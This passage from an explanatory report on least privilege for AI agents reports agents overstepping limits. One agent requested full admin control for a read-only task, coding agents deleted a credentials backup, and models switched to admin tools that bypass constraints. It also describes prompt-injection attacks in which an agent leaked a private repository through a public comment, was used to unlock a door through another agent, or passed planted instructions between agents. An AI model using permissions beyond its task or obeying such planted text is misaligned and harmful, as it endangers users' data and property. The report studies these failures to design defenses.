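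Survey respondents' understanding of permissions was worse. Each answered three multiple-choice questions about what certain permissions allow, and only 8 of 302 (3%) got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. But the screens did mislead people. They listed the permission to call phone numbers under "Services that cost you money", and about a third of respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. Even the researchers discovered only later that any app could view or edit the photo library without permission, which changed the right answer to one of their questions.

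A fifth of the coffee-shop participants could describe cancelling an installation because of permissions. Felt and colleagues hoped that this careful minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews, since 22 of the 25 participants read reviews before installing. This protection doesn't carry over to agents, because nobody else can review a question that an agent asks one user during a task.

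Phone makers later switched to asking users for permission at the moment of use. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this suits phones because an app needs only a few resources and the user is already operating it step by step. An agent may need several pieces of personal data for a single request, and approving each one could take the user as much effort as doing the task herself.

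### Rules that users write themselves

A user could instead decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls *overreach*, went beyond what the user had asked for. They included buying travel insurance, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

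One group approved or refused each action individually. For a second group, a language model allowed the eight actions it classified as fitting the task and referred the other ten to the participant. The third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

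| Who decided | Participants | Overreach blocked | Questions per person | Time spent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model first, then the participant | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The participant's own rules | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. The difference between them and the first group remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, but the difference between them and the second group did not. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them.

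The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask". Participants had to decide on 199 overreach actions under these rules, and approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Private information is the clearest case. None of the required actions needed it, so a "never" rule wouldn't have blocked any of them, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They couldn't have known when they wrote the rule that the information wouldn't be needed, and keeping the choice open must have looked prudent.

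These approvals may not all have been mistakes. An action counts as overreach because the task didn't call for it, but a user who is glad to have her assistant phone the airport has arguably authorised the call, and all 31 participants who were asked about it said yes. But before the simulation, Yan had asked everyone what an assistant should do in similar situations. Participants in the rules group were later asked about 56 actions that they had said it should *never* take, and they approved 24 of them.

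People in the group with rules also approved a larger share of the overreach they saw (67%, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups), and the reason isn't clear from the study. The study involved no real money or data, and its four broad categories may have left people with no sensible choice but "ask". Yan also added participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, although the original sample, with only 16 people in that group, gave a similar result.

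In the second group, the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved almost half of them. If the assistant had refused everything the model referred, it would have blocked all the overreach, along with 3 of the 11 required actions.

A firm rule would still need software that recognises which tools it covers. Yan built a classifier for this, but when it enforced simulated "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of the tools in the forbidden category.

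### Predicting what a user would allow

Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to spare users most decisions by predicting them. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants made 20 sets of decisions about which data to share with a tool. They could answer "always" or "never", or give a yes or no for that occasion only. In five of the sets, the assistant also requested data that the tool didn't need.

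In the study, 97% of participants shared unnecessary data at least once, and nobody made the right decision every time. When the assistant requested data it didn't need, participants shared it about 78% of the time if they believed it was necessary, and 38% of the time even when they had correctly judged it unnecessary. They also withheld data that a task required, including Social Security numbers in 46% of cases.

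Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that combines other users' choices with a language model. It works as follows:

1. A technique called *collaborative filtering*, which online shops use to recommend products, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each request. Most of the cells are empty. The program gives each user *u* and each request *r* a list of numbers, *e*<sub>u</sub> and *e*<sub>r</sub>, and fills the empty cells with the score *e*<sub>u</sub> · *e*<sub>r</sub>. People who have made similar decisions end up with similar numbers, so each person's score draws on the choices of people like her.
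2. The system keeps only the guesses for which wrongful grants and wrongful refusals both stay below 5%. These cover 35% of requests. Including the weaker guesses made the final predictions worse.
3. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives the user's own past decisions, her age, education and gender, and her answers about privacy and her use of AI. It also receives the guesses from step 2, written out as further examples.
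4. The model predicts whether she would allow or refuse the new request and gives a confidence score.

The accuracy depends on which requests it covers and on how much the system knows about the user:

| Accuracy | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 94.4% | the 25.9% of requests on which the model was most confident, leaving the rest to the user |
| 85.1% | all requests, with the user's full history of decisions |
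| 77.7% | all requests, with her decisions on one to four earlier tasks |
| 66.9% | all requests, with no history of her decisions |

The lowest figure is worse than it looks, because participants had allowed 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the data, so a program that granted every request would have been right 69.3% of the time. The predictor is still safer than that program, which would grant all the requests that the user would refuse. The predictor would grant about 31% of them without any history and 15% with a full history.

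Wu and colleagues trained and tested the system only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, more than half of participants' answers applied to one occasion only, much like the "ask" rules in Yan's study. The accuracy figures therefore cover only the decisions that people were willing to make permanent.

Predicting what a user would choose is also different from working out what a task needs. If she tends to share too much, an accurate predictor will share too much on her behalf. She would have to answer far fewer questions, but the agent would be no closer to least privilege.

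### Approval fatigue

Coding agents can ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before changing a file or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which users who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Cursor, the company behind the agent in the PocketOS case, says the problem gets worse when an engineer runs several agents at once and has to switch between their requests.

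Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that users are inattentive, since most of the requests are probably harmless. OpenAI says the program that reviews requests from its coding agent, Codex, approves around 99% of them, a rate that can't be due to fatigue.

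In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, at one point in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's commands, blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers refused only six of the commands that auto mode missed, so combining the two would have raised the total to 89.6%.

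Anthropic was testing a feature that it wanted to make the default, and the testers had nothing of their own to lose. A developer working on her company's live database would probably be more careful. But the low stakes don't easily explain the decline over a session, because they were the same at the start as at the end.

People also find ways to stop the permission requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in effect allows everything, because such a program can run any other command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks altogether. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* reports a similar problem with its users' lists of allowed commands, where even `find`, which looks harmless, gave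 agents more permissions than desired. A system that asks for permission too often can therefore end up with more unneeded permissions than one that asks less often.

### A boundary that needs no approval

Developers have adopted two remedies. The older one is a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files and networks a process can reach. The agent can work inside it without asking for permission. When Anthropic introduced sandboxing for Claude Code in October 2025, commands could by default change files only in the current project folder and connect only to approved servers, through a program outside the sandbox. The operating system enforces these limits on every program the agent's commands start. If the agent needs anything else, Claude Code asks the user for permission.

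The sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with free access to the network could leak the user's secret keys, and one with free access to files could alter the system and escape the sandbox.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use, and Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often. The companies measured their own products against different starting points, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better. Neither company reports whether users read the remaining requests more carefully.

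A sandbox is fairly easy to use correctly, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability requires, because one setting replaces hundreds of decisions. But one setting cannot closely fit every task, so an agent correcting a typo can still read and change the whole project. Anthropic also calls sandboxes high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

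Users may also misjudge what a sandbox covers. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but according to Anthropic, the agent's own file tools and any MCP servers still run directly on the user's machine. A user who turns the sandbox on could easily assume that it contains the whole agent. Even with the sandbox on, an agent with any network access can leak anything it can read.

Anthropic gave Claude Cowork, its agent for less technical users, a stronger boundary. InfoQ (2026) reports that these users are less likely to be able to judge whether shell commands are safe, so the original design ran the whole agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with access to a workspace the user selected. This follows the principle better than asking people to approve commands they can't judge.

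### A second model as the reviewer

The newer remedy is to have another model approve actions in place of the user. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the current project without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of tool calls, which may contain planted instructions. The classifier first checks each action quickly, erring towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user.

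Codex combines the two remedies. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the agent works in a sandbox and a second agent reviews requests to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what the reviewer should block, including searches for credentials and destructive actions that may be irreversible. OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person roughly 200 times less often in this mode than under manual approval.

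Anthropic tested an early version of its classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. It blocked only 0.4% of the ordinary calls but missed 17% of the cases of overstepping. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, "Clean up the PR" is a request to tidy a proposed change to the code, and doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

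Relying on a model's judgement is very easy for the user because she doesn't have to write any rules, but she can't know in advance what the agent may do. The same command might be allowed one day and blocked another because she worded an earlier message differently. She can inspect and correct a wrong sandbox setting, but she can't do that with a model's judgement.

The review also doesn't reduce the agent's privileges. OpenAI describes its version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that only the reviewer changes, not the agent's limits. Like approval by a person, the review is a form of separation of privilege, so any excess permissions remain and the protection depends on the reviewer being right each time. A reviewer can still block new excess permissions. When an Anthropic employee asked for read-only access to billing information, Claude chose a role with full administrative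 control of the cloud account, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### A person at every step

American officials disagreed at a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 about whether a person must stay involved in an AI agent's work (MeriTalk, 2026). Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said that an agent should get its own minimal privileges rather than inherit those of the employee using it. But he doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given staff cutbacks and limited contractor support. He preferred to let the tools do the work and report back, under restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said that a human always has to be in the loop and that his agency was taking that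 approach.

Rojas's argument rested on a shortage of staff, but Anthropic's experiment suggests that more staff would not be enough, because people who approve one command after another soon stop catching the dangerous ones. Phogat's position is easier to defend if being "in the loop" means making a few important decisions. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern quality rather than security, but users can hardly be approving plans by reflex.

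## Do tight permissions protect an agent that has been tricked?

An agent can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions. An attacker who can influence what the agent does can also use the permissions it needs for its user's task. Security engineers knew about this problem long before language models existed, and their standard example is a compiler from the 1970s.

### How a compiler overwrote the bills

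Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the story nearly true, with only inessential details changed.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, in a directory called SYSX. Any user could run it, and could name a file to receive debugging output.
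2. Staff later changed the compiler to collect statistics about its use in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. So that it could write there, they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called `(SYSX)BILL`. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
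4. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the bills.

The access check worked as designed, because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX. But the check didn't account for the compiler writing there on behalf of a user who had no such permission.

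Hardy rejected the obvious repairs. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other people's directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. A special rule for `(SYSX)BILL` would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the licence. To notice this, that person would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

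Applying least privilege more strictly would have helped, since the compiler could write to every file in SYSX but needed to write to only one. With permission for `(SYSX)STAT` alone, it could not have overwritten the bills. But the user could still have named `(SYSX)STAT` and destroyed the statistics, using a permission the compiler needed. Hardy reminded readers that any alternative to his solution had to protect that file too.

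He attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority. The user who started it lent it their permissions, which it was meant to use for the debugging file, and the licence gave it permission to write the statistics. When the compiler tried to open a file, it could not specify which of the two it was using. It had ambient authority, like an assistant that uses its user's login.

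Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two "hats". If the compiler used the user's hat when opening the debugging file, the request for the billing file would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. The rules for opening a file were already so complicated that Hardy needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write them down.

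Hardy's remedy was the capability token, which both identifies a file and permits writing to it. The compiler gets a token for the statistics file, and the user gives it another for the file that should receive the debugging output, so the compiler never has to use file names. A user who can't write to the billing file doesn't have a token for it and so can't pass one to the compiler. The Unix command `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt` follows the same pattern.

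### From the compiler to the agent

An email assistant that obeys a planted instruction is a confused deputy too, because it has its user's permissions but acts on text from somebody who lacks them. OpenAI's guidance for companies, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), advises security teams to verify on whose behalf an agent acts. In a prompt injection, though, the agent is still formally acting for the user, since she started it and it is using her login.

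The attacker has an easier job than the user at Tymshare, who needed an account and had to run the compiler himself. An attacker can send an email and wait for an agent to read it, and the email can contain a complete set of instructions rather than just a file name.

The most important difference is that a language model can't be repaired the way the compiler could. The compiler's source code wrote the statistics in one place and the debugging output in another, so a programmer could attach a different token to each. A language model has no such separate places. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who explained that a model receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, here meaning pieces of text. It can't reliably judge an instruction's importance by its source.

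Capability tokens therefore help an agent less than they helped the compiler. Suppose the assistant has one token for reading the mailbox and another for sending messages to Dana only. A planted instruction can't make it write to a stranger. But the model writes its messages to Dana after reading that instruction, so it may still send her something the user wanted to keep private.

### A comment on a public issue

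GitHub Agentic Workflows lets developers describe an automated job in ordinary language and have an AI agent carry it out. Its designers expected prompt injection. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that they divided each workflow into stages with explicit exchanges of data between them, and that they wanted agents to have no access to secrets such as login tokens and keys.

In July 2026, researchers at Noma Labs, part of Noma Security, reported that an agent on this service could still leak private code through an attack they named GitLost. The workflow they tested started when somebody assigned an issue (a public report or request about a project). According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the agent read the issue's title and text and used a tool to post a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's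 other repositories, including private ones. The researchers wrote an issue that looked like a routine request, and the agent read a private repository and published its contents in a comment.

The agent used only permissions the workflow already had, and it published the code through the tool meant for replies.

Commentators disagreed about what was at fault. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blamed the workflow's configuration, while The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported the researchers' view that no code change could fix the flaw. Which view is right depends on the workflow's job. If it only had to acknowledge and label issues in one public project, it didn't need access to private repositories, and removing that access would have prevented the leak.

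But suppose a company publishes the code of its app, keeps the code of its server private, and wants an agent to answer public questions such as "Why am I logged out after an hour?" The agent has to read the question, look up the answer in the private code and post a reply. In the earlier notation, *G* = *N(t)*, so the agent has no excess permissions. An attacker can still trick it into using those permissions to publish the server's code, and a checker such as Progent could allow every step.

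Many repository agents are in this position. They commonly inherit the privileges of the workflow that runs them, according to *GitInject* (2026), a study of such attacks. They read text from anonymous users while holding a credential for the repository, and they can run commands and post comments that every contributor sees. Microsoft (2026) found attempts at prompt injection in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One attacker put the instructions in an HTML comment, which people reading the issue in a browser can't see but the model still receives.

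### Rules about combinations

If an agent can be dangerous with only the permissions it needs, a reviewer has to consider what those permissions allow in combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three things that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control;
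- a way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data away.

The agent that answers public questions from private code has all three.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned a similar list into a design rule. An agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it changes state or communicates externally. The last two are broader than Willison's, so the rule also covers an agent that could follow a planted message and delete a database without sending anything out. Meta says the rule is necessary until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. Its example, an assistant called Email-Bot, has all three properties because it reads new messages from any sender, searches the existing inbox and sends replies.

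The question-answering workflow could comply by giving up any one of them:

| What the workflow gives up | How | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads only issues from approved contributors | Strangers get no answers |
| Private data | It reads only public repositories | It can't look up the server's code |
| External communication | A maintainer posts each reply | Answers have to wait for a person |

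GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that limits which repositories an agent can read and another that hides content from insufficiently trusted sources. Because the filter is outside the model, the agent can't be persuaded to bypass it by text in an issue.

These rules are stricter in one respect than least privilege, which accepts whatever permissions a task needs. The Rule of Two rejects some tasks as unsuitable for an unattended agent, however carefully someone has chosen the permissions. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, an agent that needs all three properties should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The testers' poor record in Anthropic's experiment is a reason not to expect too much from supervision, though a maintainer who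 reads each reply before it becomes public at least has a clear question to answer.

Meta's diagram, as Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes it, labels every pair of properties "Safe", which is too generous. An agent with no private data that reads public issues and posts comments could still publish false security advice under the company's name. The rule itself is worded more carefully, as a way to avoid only the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection.

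### Permissions spread over several agents

A designer might try to satisfy the Rule of Two by dividing the work, so that one agent reads untrusted text and another has the sensitive tools. This fails if the first agent can send requests to the second.

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that an agent can get another agent to do what its own permissions don't allow. They used a web search agent, which had no tool for opening doors, and an agent that controlled a household's smart locks. The search agent's hidden instructions told it to ask the lock agent to open the front door before each search. When a user searched for something, the search agent broadcast this request, and the lock agent unlocked the door. Ji and colleagues also found that an instruction planted in a web page could have the same effect, even when nobody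 had tampered with the search agent.

A review of each agent's permissions would not have revealed this, because the lock agent needed permission to open doors and the search agent didn't have it. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes a way to look for such combinations before the agents run. He keeps least privilege and adds a second test, which he calls *least autonomy*.

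The method starts from a tree of the organisation's departments and resources. The distance between two actions *a* and *b* is

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2<sup>−(2*D* + 1)</sup>

where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is one level below the top. An action in each, with *F* = 1.75, gives a distance of 1.75 × 2<sup>−3</sup>, or about 0.22. If two actions share only the top of the tree, the distance is 0.875. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

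An analyst then draws an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if *U* can write to something that *V* reads or the two can exchange messages, and if the greatest distance between the relevant actions is at least *θ*, a threshold the organisation chooses. An agent's *effective autonomy* includes its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. This is close to what Miller and Shapiro called authority, except that it counts everything a reachable agent can do, whether or not that agent would do it on request.

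A system satisfies least autonomy if:

- no agent's effective autonomy contains two actions further apart than a set limit, *τ*;
- the organisation has explicitly approved every arrow;
- no agents can combine to defeat an approval or to join domains that the organisation wants to keep apart.

One pair of agents in the example shows why the last condition is needed. A requesting agent writes evidence into a review queue. A deciding agent reads the evidence and records a decision that can give the requesting agent access to a protected release. Each agent's effective autonomy has a maximum distance of about 0.22, well below the limit of 0.5, and the organisation has approved the arrow between them. But the requesting agent can influence the decision about its own request, and anyone who tricks that agent may be able to influence the decision too.

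The theory is useful mainly as a method of review. Parisel built the example to illustrate his definitions and did not test the method on a real company's agents. The results depend on a correct map of resources, approvals and connections, which many organisations would struggle to produce. The distance measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation, rather than how much damage an action can do. Parisel acknowledges that the distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero. For the same reason, a single agent that copies code from a team's private repository to its public one might score very low, even though this is how the leak happened in the GitHub case.

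### Lampson's confinement problem

A rule about dangerous combinations of permissions treats harmless and harmful uses alike. A more selective control would let the agent read private code and post comments, but stop the code from getting into the comments. This requires software that tracks where data goes after the agent reads it.

Lampson described the general problem in 1973, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on his private data and be sure that it can't pass the data on. Stopping the program from writing files and sending messages isn't enough, because its owner may legitimately receive a bill for its use, and the program could encode some of the data in the amount. The program could also use a *covert channel*, an effect not intended for communication, such as slowing the machine down in a pattern that another program can detect.

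The public comment in the GitHub case resembles the bill. It has to go out, and outsiders have to be able to read it.

### CaMeL's fixed plan

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced a system called CaMeL in 2025, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models, so that the one that chooses the actions never reads untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. For the request "Find Dana's message about the budget meeting and put the meeting in my calendar", the steps would be roughly these:

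1. The *privileged model* receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program for the whole task before any tool runs.
2. An interpreter, ordinary software that carries out a program line by line, runs the search. It stores Dana's message in a variable, and the privileged model never sees the contents.
3. The *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the message and returns the date and time.
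4. The interpreter keeps a record of where each value came from and which other values it depends on. Before every tool call, it checks this record against the security policies.
5. If the policies allow it, the interpreter creates the calendar event.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```
message = search_mail(sender="Dana", subject="budget meeting")
start   = quarantined_model("Find the date and time", message)
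create_event(title="Budget meeting", start=start)
```

If Dana's message contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, the quarantined model may be tricked by it, but nothing gets forwarded because the program has no line that sends mail. The program has separate places in the code for separate purposes, as Hardy's compiler did and a single model does not. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the property *control-flow integrity*. Untrusted data may determine which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

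The policies apply to the data itself. For example, a policy might forbid sending an email if its text derives from private data that the recipient has no right to read. Schneider's customer database example requires this kind of rule.

### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether a group of agents is secure if each one uses CaMeL. They built a system where a coordinating agent could call a database agent and a notification agent, and told it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database record contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

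The database agent and the coordinator both followed their original programs. The coordinator then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the instruction and added a line that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

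They also prove that the problem is general. The proof covers any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data and a user can ask an agent to use one tool's result in a call to another tool or agent. In any such hierarchy, some request will place untrusted data in another agent's instructions, even if every agent is secure on its own.

The proposed remedy, *multi-CaMeL*, splits each call between agents into instructions, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and data, which that model doesn't read. The interpreter refuses any call whose instructions depend on the output of a tool. Similarly, in Hardy's solution, the user passed the compiler a token for a file instead of a name that the compiler had to interpret.

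To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, the benchmark used for Progent, to systems with several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models, without any data-flow policies:

| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
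| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In each agent, every attack that succeeded despite CaMeL was boundary laundering. Shumailov worked on both CaMeL and this evaluation, so the evaluation isn't fully independent, but it reports a failure of the original design.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that better models will make such systems unnecessary. The attacks were a fixed set. In a large public competition, people could adapt their attacks, and some worked against every leading model tested. CaMeL's protection against new steps doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so rewording the planted text shouldn't defeat it.

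These defenses made the agents considerably less useful. On 112 maintenance tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the reductions were 13.4 points with CaMeL and a further 0.85 with Multi-CaMeL.

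Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to plan before it had seen any data. If a search returned something unexpected, an ordinary agent could try another tool, but CaMeL could only follow branches it had already written. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, which the next step used as if it were correct. A request to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email is particularly hard to handle, because the privileged model has to plan the work without reading the list.

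### False content in an allowed message

A fixed plan does not ensure that the data passing through it is true. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to grant access to her daughter, whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that listed his own ID as the guest's, so the agent gave him access to the house.

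This is the same problem as the fraudulent invoice. A policy could reject any ID that came from a message, but then the agent couldn't do what the owner asked. She would have to get the ID from a source she trusts or check it herself.

The GitHub case is difficult for a related reason. CaMeL could set the plan in advance, so that the agent reads the question, searches the private code, drafts an answer and posts it. Planted text could still lead the quarantined model to copy the server's code into the draft, and the next step would publish it. A policy could forbid public comments that derive from private code, but that would block every useful answer, since each one derives from that code. Somebody has to decide which private facts the public may know, and that can't be determined from a record of where the data came from.

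The record can also miss some information. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if a private email mentions a lawsuit. If `urgent` is still "no" at the end, that reveals that the email doesn't mention a lawsuit, even though the program copied no text from it. Garby, Gordon and Sands found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies of this kind, and Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits the weakness.

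### Mandatory rules for agents

Ji and colleagues published their own system, SEAgent, in January 2026. It doesn't require a fixed plan. It adapts the mandatory access control of SELinux, in which labels and central rules determine what each program may do. Before the agents run, someone labels every tool, agent and database. A tool's labels include whether it reads or writes, how sensitive its operation is and whether its results come from a trusted source. Ji and colleagues had a language model propose the labels and people check them.

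While the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of who has passed information to whom. Before a tool runs, it looks for forbidden paths in the graph. The main rule against prompt injection is, in simplified notation:

```
deny  tool A -> ... -> tool B
when  A returns unfiltered content from outside
and   B writes or executes
and   B has moderate or high sensitivity
```

A similar rule stops an unverified agent from reaching any tool above low sensitivity, even through other agents. In the smart-lock example, SEAgent traces the path from the search agent through the lock agent to the door and blocks the final call without having to determine whether the message was an attack.

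With SEAgent's rules, no attack succeeded on either of two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Without protection, 39.1% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on different tasks. SEAgent wrongly blocked none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed three or more. In both of the wrongly blocked tasks, the agent looked something up in Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Labelling Wikipedia as trusted would have prevented these errors, but it would be risky because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

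The low rate of false alarms may not carry over to tasks like those in AgentDojo, which often combine outside content with sensitive actions. If the user's mailbox counts as an unfiltered outside source, the rule above would stop her assistant from paying any invoice it found there, even a genuine one. Ji and colleagues also tested SEAgent on groups of agents planning travel and arranging mortgages, but with the rules switched off. It completed at least as many tasks as an unprotected system, but this doesn't show how much useful work the rules would prevent.

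SEAgent's accuracy fell somewhat when it also managed the agent's memory between requests. It then got 68.3% of tool calls right on average, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. On tasks that needed two tools, it got only 50.0% right, compared with 74.4%. The memory component clears the agent's working text after each request and brings back only selected items, along with a record of where they came from. Without some such precaution, an instruction planted during one request could take effect in the next.

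When no rule applies, SEAgent allows the access, whereas SELinux refuses it, following the principle of fail-safe defaults. SEAgent's default keeps more tasks running but leaves open any dangerous path that nobody thought to forbid. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their tasks only when an attacker's text prompts them to, so they did not test what an agent does with permissions it doesn't need when nobody is trying to trick it.

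## Does an agent left to choose use no more privilege than it needs?

This question hardly arises for ordinary programs. A backup program with permission to install software won't install any, because its author wrote no code to do so. Its excess permissions go unused unless a bug or an attacker causes the program to use them. An agent, however, chooses its steps as it works, from everything its permissions allow, so it can use a permission it doesn't need during a harmless task, even when nobody is trying to trick it.

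In a small example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains two project files, two pieces of rubbish and an old backup of credentials. The agent should delete only the rubbish. Four coding agents each kept a different selection of files, and three deleted the credentials. All of them needed permission to delete files in that folder, so checking only that permission would not have caught the mistake. Users rarely list what is off-limits, so the agent has to work it out from context.

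### Six tools that all do the job

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks for measuring how agents choose tools in eight fields such as coding, healthcare and education. Each task comes with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any one of which is enough to complete it. The broad tools use an administrator's authority, skip safety checks, expose more data, affect more people or make longer-lasting changes than the task requires. Two language models judged whether each tool could complete its task alone, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases.

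The agent has up to five turns. The first call to each narrow tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions, and the second succeeds. Broad tools work on the first call. In one task, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The small model Qwen3-4B called the ordinary enrolment tool, which returned an error message with an instruction to retry. The model then switched to an administrator's tool that enrolled the student by bypassing the usual constraints. Similarly, when a credential didn't match, the PocketOS agent looked for a token that would work.

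Yang and colleagues' main measure is the *over-privileged tool use rate*, the share of tasks in which the agent calls a broad tool while at least one narrow tool is still untried. Six of the eleven models they tested had a rate above 30%. Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, had the highest rate at 64.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest at 2.6%.

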